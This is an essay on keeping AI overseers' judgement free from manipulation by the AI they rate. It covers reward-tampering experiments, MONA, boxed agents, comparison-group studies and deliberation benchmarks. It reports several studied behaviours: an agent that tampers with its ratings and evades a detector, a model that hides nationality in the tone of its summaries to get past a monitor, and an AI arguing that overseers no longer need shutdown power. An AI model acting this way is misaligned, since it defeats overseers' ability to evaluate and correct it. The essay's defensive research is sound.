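Suppose the supervisor would rate a helpful action 7 and a tampering action 2, and that carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the agent receives 7 for helping and 12 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 is equally likely to be added to either action's rating, so the helpful action stays 5 points ahead on average.

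Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and the distance between two movable blocks stored each rating. An agent with standard training tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. The better of the two decoupled methods reduced this to 6%, the same rate as an agent trained on ratings it couldn't alter. A similar agent that learned from ratings of the actions it actually took tampered in 18%. Adding a tampering detector to standard training didn't help, because the agent learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time.

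The supervisor in this experiment was a program, so it couldn't be persuaded. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. Flattery that makes a rater more generous towards everything would fit that assumption, but persuasion about a particular value would not. If the agent convinces a rater that patients always want the truth, ratings will rise for actions that volunteer a prognosis and fall for actions that withhold one. The agent isn't rewarded for sending the message, but training then pushes it towards the view the message promoted. And if the rated action is itself an argument, the rater still has to read it and could be persuaded by it.

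*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later method from Google DeepMind, rewards each step an AI takes only with the overseer's approval at the time, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The AI then has no incentive to use one step to make the next easier to approve.

In one test of MONA, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only its summary. The experimenters had set up the test so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant who was otherwise identical. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

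The hidden signals returned when the experimenters based approval of a summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. An evaluator who judges an AI's advice by what other people did with it has a similar problem. Even if she never hears the AI's case, the AI can win her approval by influencing those people.

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the AI still has an incentive to convince a rater that a single action will turn out well. They add that MONA removes an incentive but can't guarantee a model won't manipulate people for other reasons. They don't recommend it for today's systems, partly because an AI trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise as good. Experts at first took one of the Go program AlphaGo's best moves for a blunder, and a human overseer would probably not have approved it.

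### A closed room and a default opinion

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed putting the AI in a sealed room with a human operator, who types to it and rates its replies. The AI tries to maximise its ratings only for the current session, which ends before the door opens, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues proved that such an AI would probably not seek outside power in the long run, if accurate models that include the outside world's reactions take more memory than models that leave them out. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

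The design leaves only the operator exposed to the AI's persuasion. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and that its answers need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. They think this is fixable because operators who discover that a proposal was bad can return better informed and ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal.

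Dai worried about a subtler failure, in which the AI persuades the operator of a worldview that makes high ratings seem deserved, and the operator then spreads it to people outside. The reply was that the ratings give the AI no reason to make the operator influential. Even so, an auditor should give the operator's endorsement little weight, and anyone the operator has talked to may have heard the AI's case secondhand.

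Another approach lets people talk to the AI but does not count changes in their beliefs toward its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be, as political beliefs may be. They score the AI as if people's beliefs had developed as they would have under some default behaviour.

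In the invented two-sided test, 71% of reviewers approved the prognosis rule after hearing the case for it. Suppose 50% would approve it after a neutral summary. An AI rewarded for actual approval gains 21 percentage points by arguing for the rule. If the AI is instead scored on the approval expected after a default neutral summary, its score uses 50% whether or not it argues for the rule, so arguing gains it nothing. However, the developer has to estimate what the reviewers would have thought, which is difficult for beliefs that nobody can observe directly.

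Farquhar and colleagues (2022) tried the method on a simulated system that recommended articles. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method therefore removes the incentive to change beliefs but does not prevent changes that happen as a side effect.

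### Short messages

An overseer who has to hear something from the AI could limit how much it says. Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a list that people have checked for safety. People can read a list of 32 answers in advance, and the oracle's choice from it carries at most five bits of information, equivalent to five yes-or-no choices, while a free reply of a few hundred words could contain almost any argument.

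Christiano proposed dividing large questions into small ones and having each person see only a short message about one of them. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, with enough exchanges and long enough answers, an AI in Cohen and colleagues' room would get the best ratings through hypnosis or something like it, so he suggested limiting both. The persuasion experiments offer some support for this, since the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when its replies were shorter and slower.

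Many short messages can still add up to a long one. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. If developers can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message. Developers therefore need to reward each answer before asking the next question. Even one-line messages can mislead, as some did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Short messages may also lack the space to explain why a rule is good.

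| Design | Influence that no longer pays | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Persuading people who read an answer | Unintended effects of the answers people read |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering that raises all ratings equally | Changing a rater's view of particular values |
| MONA | Preparing the rater over several steps | Persuading the rater within one step |
| Boxed myopic agent | Influencing people outside the room | Convincing the operator |
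| Path-specific objective | Changing beliefs to earn a higher score | Changing beliefs as a side effect |
| Short messages | Long arguments, which the AI can't send | Steering people by the choice of answer |

Only a small part of this has been tested. The experiments used simulated users, programs or language models as supervisors, and none had a strong persuader argue about values to real people.

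### What an insulated panel doesn't know

People want advice from a capable AI because it may know things they don't. But a forecast of what an uninformed panel will decide reflects the panel's ignorance. If the AI knew of a serious flaw in the prognosis rule that the panel would miss, it would still forecast approval.

Whether insulation is worth this loss depends on how far the overseers can trust the AI. In the earlier example, an honest AI's warnings cut approval of bad values to 5%, while a dishonest persuader raised it to 90%. Reviewers who listen do better than the insulated reviewers' ratio of 4.5 only if *h*, the probability that the AI would hold back if the values were bad, is above about 0.81. If not knowing the facts lowered the insulated reviewers' ratio to 2, listening would be better whenever *h* was above 0.5. Insulation is therefore most useful when people can judge the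 question themselves and have little independent reason to trust the AI.

Developers can also narrow the gap in knowledge. Since they convene few panels, they can give each one months to study the question and money to hire experts. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) suggest that overseers could delegate the evaluation to a research team or a prediction market, but warn that this can bring back the hidden signals. Traders forecasting the results of the loan decisions might detect an applicant's nationality from a summary's tone and predict a good result, without mentioning that the model was breaking the rules.

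The panel could also put factual questions to a counterfactual oracle, such as how many patients would still be distressed a year after hearing a prognosis they hadn't requested. Researchers would run the study whenever the answer was sealed, which would give the oracle a reason to answer accurately. Letting the panel choose the questions guards against an AI that reports only the facts that suit its case. The panel would still have to think of the important questions and decide how much distress matters compared with knowledge.

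Insulation could do the most harm at that last step. If the AI has a sound moral argument that nobody on the panel would think of, the panel won't hear it. A later section covers whether societies can protect their deliberation and still learn from such arguments.

### Years of earlier conversation

The panel members will have had other conversations with AI systems. Someone who sits on a panel in 2030 may have used an AI assistant every day for years and absorbed its views on honesty, risk and how far to trust AIs. Keeping one answer from her doesn't restore the opinions she would have had without the assistant.

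Suppose years of such conversations raise the panel's approval of bad values from 20% to 45%, while its approval of good values stays at 90%. The likelihood ratio of the panel's approval falls from 4.5 to 2, even though nobody on the panel has heard the AI's case for the rule. An AI that accurately forecasts the panel's verdicts will reproduce this shift and score well.

One reply is that such influence isn't aimed at any particular sign-off. If developers reward an AI only for forecasts about insulated panels, it gains nothing from influencing people's opinions in the 99,000 conversations that don't count, so any effect should be less harmful than deliberate persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) say this depends on stability, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and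 many influences pull them in different directions, but they say stability is hard to prove. If most people use a few assistants with similar training, the influences may all pull the same way.

The way developers choose between models could also bring the incentive back. In the recommendation simulation, the best-performing systems periodically replaced the worst, which favoured systems whose users had become more predictable. Suppose a company trains an assistant one answer at a time but keeps whichever version users approve of most after a year. Versions that gradually changed their users' values would have an advantage, even though no single answer was rewarded for changing them.

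Developers could make the comparison with insulated panels fairer by recruiting people who have used AI very little, though such people may differ from others in age, income or outlook. They could also record panels' verdicts now and compare them with later verdicts on the same rules, but people change their minds for many reasons besides AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need control groups of people kept away from it.

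## Comparing exposed and unexposed people

To find out how far an AI has changed its overseers' views, an auditor needs to know what they would think if they had never encountered its arguments. Researchers can estimate this by keeping a comparison group away from the AI and comparing their views with those of people exposed to it. Unlike some insulated designs, this doesn't remove the AI's incentive to persuade, but it can detect unintended influence, and the auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand which methods count as manipulation.

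### Measuring the shift

Suppose researchers ask 800 reviewers to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that medical chatbots should volunteer a grim prognosis. A random half then discusses the rule with the AI while the other half chats with it about travel, and everyone rates the rule again. If the exposed group's average rises from 48 to 59 and the unexposed group's from 48 to 51, the researchers subtract 3 from 11 and estimate the AI's influence at 8 points. The 3 points might come from a news story or from second thoughts. Because the groups were assigned at random, the exposed group would probably have moved about as much as the unexposed group if it hadn't discussed the rule with the AI. The subtraction also removes most of the regression to the mean that made Teng and colleagues' results hard to interpret.

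How to interpret the difference between exposed and unexposed people depends on what the unexposed people do instead. If they only fill in a survey, the exposed people can more easily guess what the study is about, so *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had every participant talk to a chatbot. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), the people without an AI partner worked alone, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having a dialogue. The paper suggests adding a control group in which people talk to each other. Outside a study, people may also talk to an AI instead of reading a newspaper column or arguing with a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues list how often this happens as an open question.

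Two groups will differ a little by chance, so small shifts need large studies. For a study that detects a real shift 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, the number of people needed is

people in each group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, the required sample size grows quickly as the shift gets smaller. The last column uses a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new causal claims.

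| Shift to detect | People per group (5%) | People per group (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 60 | 100 |
| 5 points | 400 | 670 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 16,600 |

The AI's effect was roughly thirteen points right after the policy conversations described earlier and roughly two points five to ten months later. An auditor therefore needs about forty times as many people to detect the lasting effect as to detect the immediate one.

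If people's ratings are stable, researchers can use smaller groups by comparing how much each person's rating changes. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a spread of about 16 points instead of 25, and 160 people per group are enough to detect a 5-point shift.

One-point shifts could still matter if they add up. Suppose each of ten successive models moves overseers one point in the same direction. A developer who tests every model on two groups of 400 would miss each shift more than 90% of the time, although the shifts total ten points.

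### Whether the reasons did the work

A difference between the groups is evidence that exposure moved people, but an auditor can't tell from it which group is right. The exposed reviewers may have learned something true about patients' distress, or the AI may have left out the patients who were glad to know. The groups' averages could also match even if exposure moved people, because the AI might have made supporters keener and opponents more hostile. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, therefore separately measures whether people moved relative to one another, whether the group as a whole spread out or drew together, and whether people with extreme views softened them.

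Researchers can test how much of a shift in approval comes from the AI's reasons by listing every reason it gave and having unexposed people discuss the list without an AI present. In the earlier invented figures, 50% of reviewers approved the prognosis rule after a neutral summary and 71% after hearing the AI's case. If 68% of the unexposed people approve after their discussion, the reasons probably account for most of the shift. If only 54% do, most of it depended on something else in the conversation, such as flattery, trust in a familiar assistant or the order in which the AI made its points. Discussion changes minds by itself, so other unexposed groups should discuss the rule without the list.

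This test has two weaknesses. First, people talk more slowly than an AI writes, so a group that gets through only part of the list may change its views less even if the AI did nothing improper. The groups therefore need enough time to discuss the whole list. Second, the test can identify influence that depends on the AI's way of talking, but a persuasive fallacy could pass it. A misleading selection of true facts still misleads when a neighbour repeats it, unless somebody in the group knows what is missing.

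Studying people in discussion groups also requires more participants, because group members influence one another and their ratings aren't independent. With groups of ten, if 5% of the variation in ratings lies between groups, a study that would otherwise need 400 exposed and 400 unexposed people needs 580 of each.

### Deliberative Polls as a benchmark

Convening such groups for every rule would be slow. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead used discussions that had already taken place. Its standard is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and survey them again after they have discussed the proposals in small groups and questioned competing experts. Some of these polls also have comparison groups. According to Participedia,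 the organisers of America in One Room, a 2019 poll of American voters, selected a control group.

The benchmark draws on four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants and 65 proposals. More than half of the proposals concern how chatbots should behave, and these are very similar to the rules that overseers of an AI have to judge. Examples include whether chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default, and whether developers should train them to offer friendship but not romance.

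Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each one of 12 policy topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker, and nobody asked them to persuade. Even so, about 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views.

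For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking to an AI with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for questions on both US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). If the proposals were independent, these p-values would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, but proposals on the same topic are related, so this is only a rough guide. Hewitt and colleagues add that noise in both datasets probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

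People who had talked about travel showed no sign of the association (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues therefore conclude that discussing the issue, and not just chatting with an AI, produced it. That seems likely, but the travel group was a third as large as the other one, so its averages were noisier and a real correlation would have been harder to find.

The researchers read the main result as evidence that the models' influence is broadly desirable, at least at first sight. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt are more cautious in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a shorter account of the project. They don't consider a perfect correlation ideal, and they treat the benchmark mainly as a warning system, where a correlation of zero or below would be concerning.

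The polls on US policy narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but talking to an AI left the gap about the same. People's answers also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, although the difference from the travel group could be chance (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear more than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test this. If they are right, reviewers already inclined to approve a rule could become more convinced after talking to an AI, even if the average opinion hardly changes.

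Hewitt and colleagues also found that the six models influenced people in much the same way, but the experiment could have missed sizeable differences. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, groups of that size would reliably reveal only differences of about 15 points or more on a single proposal.

The main objection is that agreement with deliberated opinion is only a proxy for good influence. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, or by telling them only one side. Polls and models might also push people the same way because the briefing materials and the models' training data both lean towards what educated commentators think, whether or not the commentators are right. Experts have to choose what goes into the materials, and Hewitt and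 colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this from a neutral standpoint. They also note that a model might have a better influence than the poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the participants never heard, so they want people to investigate large departures from the poll case by case.

Using the benchmark to check an AI's own values would be even harder. An AI could match the polls on taxes and voting but depart from them on questions about its own powers, where few polls exist. And if developers trained a model to match the polls, the match would no longer be good evidence about its influence elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a training target, and they find departures from the polls especially worrying when they benefit the company behind the model.

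### When the unexposed group hears the case too

A comparison group is useful only while its members remain unexposed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimated that 13% of the control group had used AI against the rules. There was direct evidence for 6%, and the rest was inferred from sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. Some people given AI never used it, so AI use differed between the groups by only about 70 percentage points. If exposure moves people by 5 points, a study with the same gap in use would measure an effect of about 3.5 points and need 800 people in each group, instead of 400, to detect it.

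The spread of the AI's argument through conversation is harder to notice, as when a reviewer repeats it to a colleague over lunch. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, tested for such spillover among patients without a chatbot. It compared those whose doctors had also seen chatbot users with those whose doctors had not, and found no significant differences. The paper acknowledges that doctors could still have learned from one another, although prescribing among the unexposed doctors stayed stable. A developer could likewise compare the unexposed colleagues of exposed reviewers with reviewers in another office. If only the colleagues' views have changed, the AI's argument has probably reached them secondhand.

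Dropping everyone who knows an exposed person isn't a good solution, because the people who remain are unusual. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) excluded comparison authors who had ever worked with a coauthor who wrote with AI, which left authors who were probably less well connected in general. Reviewers whose friends and colleagues all avoid AI would be at least as unusual.

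When the AI's case leaks to the unexposed group, the AI's influence usually looks smaller than it is. A difference between the groups is still evidence of influence, but finding no difference becomes weaker evidence against influence as the leaks grow. If everyone has heard the AI's case, directly or through others, the two groups will agree even if the AI has moved them all by 20 points.

How much the shortage of people unexposed to AI matters depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Few people now have had no contact with AI, but many haven't heard a particular AI's case for a particular rule. An auditor can therefore still use a comparison group to test whether that case influenced people's endorsement of the rule, but the result won't include any effect that earlier AI conversations had on both groups.

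### Staggered release and sealed surveys

Developers could measure broader influence by staggering exposure. For example, a company could release a new assistant in 60 towns, with 20 chosen at random to get it in January, 20 in May and the last 20 in September. Researchers could then compare the January towns with the other 40 until May, and with the September towns until September. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises randomising at the level at which people affect one another, and choosing whole towns keeps most conversations between friends within one group. But the comparison lasts only eight months, and it measures the new assistant against whatever people in the waiting towns were already using.

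Once every group has had some exposure, researchers can use forecasts instead. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) considers how to estimate what would have happened without a treatment, using either untreated groups or a forecast. Its method allows for effects that spread to untreated groups, provided that researchers know which of those groups the treatment has reached and how strongly. To apply a forecast to overseers, researchers would project the overseers' views forward from surveys taken before the AI arrived. If their actual views differ greatly from the projection, something has changed them, though it need not be the AI.

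Such forecasts depend on old records, such as the Deliberative Polls of 2019 and 2021, which took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers who record people's views now, as suggested in the previous section, could seal the answers together with the exact wording of the questions so that no one can adjust the questions later. Sealing would also keep the answers out of AI training data. A model trained on them could learn what people thought before and keep its influence within the range of ordinary drift.

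When researchers open a sealed survey and ask the questions again, they could look for AI's part in the change by comparing questions. For each of, say, 200 questions, they would record which way the most widely used assistants lean and how strongly. If opinion has moved towards the assistants' answers where they lean strongly, and in no particular direction where they don't, AI influence becomes a more likely explanation. But assistants learn from what people write, so they may instead be following a change that people started.

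Old surveys also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant information had changed within a few years of the last poll. Surveys on questions such as whether to tell a dying patient the truth probably stay current longer, since fewer of the relevant facts change from year to year.

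## Staying open to sound moral correction

Sealed panels protect overseers' judgement from an AI's influence, and comparison groups show how the AI has changed it. If that judgement was wrong to begin with, protecting it preserves the mistake. An overseer whom no argument can move is safe from manipulation, but an AI that noticed a moral error she shares with everyone around her could not help her correct it.

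People have held such errors with great confidence. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition asking their fellow Quakers how people who would hate to be slaves could buy and sell others. Local meetings thought the question too weighty for them to decide and passed it up to the yearly meeting, which declined to rule on it. In the 1730s Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay, who had denounced slaveholders in print. For over twenty years, John Woolman visited slaveholding Quakers at home and reasoned with them. In 1776 the yearly meeting in Philadelphia decided to expel members who refused to free their slaves. Argument helped to overturn the judgement that a Christian may own slaves, which most members had been content to leave alone, though a wider religious reform also contributed. In 1700, that judgement could easily have passed a two-sided test of resistance to persuasion.

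### The case for not listening

Scott Alexander defended a policy of ignoring convincing arguments in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them devastating, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after he read other pseudohistorians. Some were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, since Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now shows him a brilliant argument against them, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

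His reasoning is the same as in premise 3. If false arguments about ancient history convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the opinion he started with. Alexander thinks this is how most people should respond to most arguments. People do well to reject whatever sounds weird if any politician, swindler or smooth-talking lover could out-argue them.

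Overseers could use his method to find out how gullible they are about values. A reviewer could ask an AI to argue, on different days, for several moral revisions that can't all be right. If she finds each of them convincing, her conviction is weak evidence that any one of them is right. This takes less work than a two-sided test and, unlike a comparison of two groups, measures her own judgement.

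History also includes a case where refusing to listen would have helped. A law student who had researched American eugenics commented under Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The US Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons, and the student couldn't say whether his Catholicism, his stubbornness or something else had led him to the right answer.

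Ignoring arguments leaves a person with the opinion she already had, so the policy is only as good as that opinion. Alexander could fall back on archaeologists, but overseers may have no equivalent for values. Nguyen (2018) suggests in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that morality may be a "cognitive island", a subject in which no empirical test can show whether a supposed expert really is one. An overseer who can't rely on experts will probably fall back on what the people around her believe, and Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

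At the end, Alexander makes a larger concession, that people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and spread the idea until ordinary people will consider it. Lay and Woolman were such people. He is glad that they exist and that most people are harder to move. He thinks medicine works similarly, because doctors ignore exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews have confirmed them. Such a system needs some people who listen early and a slow procedure through which everyone else can learn from them.

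### Why being sure is not enough

An overseer might have a different reason for not listening, namely that she already knows the answer. Saul Kripke showed in a 1972 lecture that this can look like a proof. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his steps, which for an overseer would run as follows:

1. She knows that some moral claim is true.
2. Any evidence against a true claim is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion.
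3. So she knows that any evidence against her claim is misleading.
4. She wants above all to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any future evidence against the claim influence her.

Every step looks reasonable, yet the conclusion recommends dogmatism. The best-known reply is Gilbert Harman's, from 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. I know that my car is in the car park, so I know that any evidence to the contrary would be misleading. Then a reliable colleague reports that he saw a car just like mine being towed away. After hearing him, I may no longer know where my car is. If I don't, I also no longer know that his report is misleading, so step 3, which was true when I reasoned it out, is no longer true once I have heard the report.

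Kripke answered that he meant a resolution made in advance. Someone who sees the danger can take care never to hear the colleague's report. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly retells Charles Peirce's story about a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper. The friend argued that Peirce admitted free trade was the true doctrine but was no economist, so the paper might mislead him into believing in protectionism.

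*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts that this can be rational. It argues that someone who really knows a claim, and cares only about avoiding false beliefs and keeping true ones, may ignore all evidence against it. It also distinguishes what a person should do given the facts from what she should do given what she can tell. Given the facts, a sick woman should drink the unlabelled cure in front of her, though she has no idea that she should.

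This concession doesn't help overseers much, because they can't tell by introspection whether they know something or are only confident of it. A slaveholding Quaker and an abolitionist could both have followed Kripke's five steps in 1700, and the argument could have been sound for at most one of them. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Kelly also objects that a dogmatist's beliefs can depend on whom she happens to consult first. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree about something on which she has no opinion yet. She consults one, forms a belief, and from then on dismisses the other. If she had visited them in the opposite order, she would have ended up with the opposite view, and the order might depend only on whose office is closer to her home. An AI can therefore easily capture a dogmatic overseer by being the first to persuade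 her on a question she hasn't considered, because she will then dismiss any later critic.

Kelly uses two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato, to describe a better way for prior conviction to influence a person. In both, Cebes is sure that people don't have immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes concludes from this certainty alone that the argument must contain a flaw. In the other, the same certainty makes him examine the argument so closely that he finds an ambiguity he would otherwise have missed. Only the second Cebes has a good reason for rejecting the argument, and the ambiguity would be a good reason for anyone to reject it, whatever they thought about souls.

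But scrutiny can be one-sided too. When experimenters showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed set of studies, the two sides moved further apart. Both looked harder for faults in the studies they disliked, and most of the faults they found were real. A careful overseer could find a real flaw in every argument for changing her values and never look for flaws in the arguments for keeping them. She could correct for this by asking someone to attack the existing rule as hard as she attacks the proposed one.

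Even so, an overseer need not accept every argument that she can't answer. Kelly thinks Zeno's contemporaries were justified in rejecting his arguments that motion is impossible, though they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to say what was wrong with them. An overseer who hears a seemingly flawless argument for torturing children for fun can reasonably trust her own judgement over the argument. But slaveholders might have claimed to be just as certain of their judgement. It seems safer to reject unanswered arguments this way only when they defend something almost everyone regards as cruel. An argument for sparing someone from harm deserves more consideration, because accepting it by mistake usually does less harm.

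In 1967, I. J. Good published a proof that gathering more evidence maximises expected value if doing so takes almost no resources. The proof assumes that the person responds to the evidence correctly, as the ideal overseer did in the models of persuasion, so it doesn't show that a real overseer should always listen. A conversation with a strong persuader can do a lot of harm, because it may leave her judgement worse than it was before.

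### When distrust feeds on argument

Developers who warn overseers about a persuasive AI could go too far and make the overseers distrust everything it says. Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members haven't heard some relevant voices, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. Exposure to the missing arguments can burst a bubble, but it can make an echo chamber worse. The philosopher Endre Begby calls the mechanism evidential preemption. Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, who will therefore deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders do deny it, the members aren't swayed, because they expected the denial, and they trust the leader more because he predicted it.

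A developer could cause the same thing by accident. Suppose it tells reviewers that the AI will offer clever arguments for changing their values. When the AI offers one, reviewers will discount it and trust the warning more, even if the argument is sound. Warnings about specific techniques are safer because reviewers can check whether an argument uses the technique. If it doesn't, that counts in the AI's favour.

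Insulated evaluators are in a bubble. They haven't heard the AI's case, but nobody has taught them to distrust it, so they can still consider it later. Overseers whose employer has convinced them that every moral suggestion from an AI is an attack are in an echo chamber, and may be unable to learn from an AI even after it has proved trustworthy. Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber may require someone to rebuild most of their beliefs.

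Distrust is sometimes justified. Nguyen says that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt and trying to undermine his true beliefs. Carey and Ventham (2025) go further in *There is no fresh air*, arguing that everyone belongs to many echo chambers at once and needs them, because people are too limited and fallible to evaluate every source from scratch. If they are right, overseers can't avoid trusting some sources more than others, and can only choose how an argument from a distrusted source might still reach them.

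### One hundred proposed revisions

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI proposes 100 revisions to people's moral views and 10 of them are sound. Overseers could accept every revision whose argument convinces them, accept none, or accept only those that pass a series of checks.

| Policy | Sound revisions accepted | Unsound revisions accepted | Share of accepted revisions that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
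| Open | 9 of 10 | 60 of 90 | 13% |
| Screened | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 40% |
| Closed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | – |

Compared with the open policy, the screen rejects three more sound revisions and 51 more unsound ones. It is six times as likely to accept a sound revision as an unsound one, while the open policy is only 1.35 times as likely. Even so, most of the revisions the screen accepts are unsound, because unsound proposals outnumber sound ones by nine to one.

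The best policy depends on how much good a sound revision does compared with the harm an unsound one does. If the two are equal, the open policy does 9 units of good and 60 of harm, the screened policy does 6 and 9, and the closed policy is best because it does neither. The screened policy becomes better than the closed one when a sound revision does more than 1.5 times as much good as an unsound one does harm. The open policy becomes better than the screened one only when that ratio exceeds 17. Freeing slaves might do enough good to exceed it. A small improvement in how a chatbot phrases bad news would not, unless a mistake about phrasing did less than a seventeenth as much harm.

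Overseers should therefore screen some proposals more strictly than others. If an AI argues that chatbots should volunteer a grim prognosis, a light screen is enough, because a wrong decision would distress some patients until the developer changed the rule back. If it argues that people no longer need the power to shut it down, a wrong decision could be permanent and very harmful, and the AI stands to gain from persuading overseers whether or not the argument is sound. Overseers could reasonably refuse to accept that conclusion from the AI until they have strong independent evidence that the AI is trustworthy.

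A society that can easily undo its mistakes can be more open to moral correction, because each mistake does less harm. Suppose overseers discover eight in ten of the unsound revisions after a year and undo them, and that a revision they undo does a tenth of the harm of a permanent one. The average harm falls to 28% of what it was. The screened policy then beats the closed one once the good from a sound revision is about 0.4 times the harm from a permanent mistake, and the open policy wins when that ratio is above about 4.8.

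The results also depend on who proposes the revisions. If half of the AI's proposals were sound, 86% of those that passed the same screen would be sound. If only 2% were, the figure would be 11%. A screen of this strength can't make up for a source that mostly proposes unsound revisions, so overseers need to know something about the AI before they can judge how likely a revision that passes is to be sound.

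Rejecting a sound revision usually does less lasting damage than accepting an unsound one, because somebody can propose it again. But unsound revisions can also be proposed again. If the AI puts all 100 revisions through the screen three times, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, about 9 sound and 24 unsound revisions eventually pass, and the sound share of accepted revisions falls from 40% to 28%. Overseers can limit this by reconsidering a rejected revision only when somebody brings a new reason or evidence.

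### Delay, trials and restatement

Delay is the simplest check. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect on policy attitudes mostly faded within a year. An overseer who waits that long before deciding, without discussing the question with the AI in the meantime, will probably be free of most of its influence. She may also have forgotten some good reasons, so someone other than the AI should keep a plain written summary of the arguments for her to read.

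Waiting gives up little of a sound revision's benefit if the decision will last a long time. Suppose each revision, once accepted, does its good or harm every year for the next 200 years. Overseers could apply the screen now, or wait ten years and cut the number of unsound revisions that pass from nine to five. Waiting is better unless a sound revision does more than about 14 times as much good as an unsound one does harm. But this calculation leaves out who is harmed during the wait. Eighty-eight years passed between the Germantown petition and the decision of 1776, and the people whom Quakers enslaved in that time had no part in the deliberation.

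A trial lets people see some of the consequences before they commit. One hospital group could adopt the prognosis rule for a year, under a resolution that it lapses unless renewed. Without automatic lapse, the rule would stay in force whenever nobody bothered to object. The developer should write down in advance what would count as failure, such as a certain rise in the number of patients who stop treatment.

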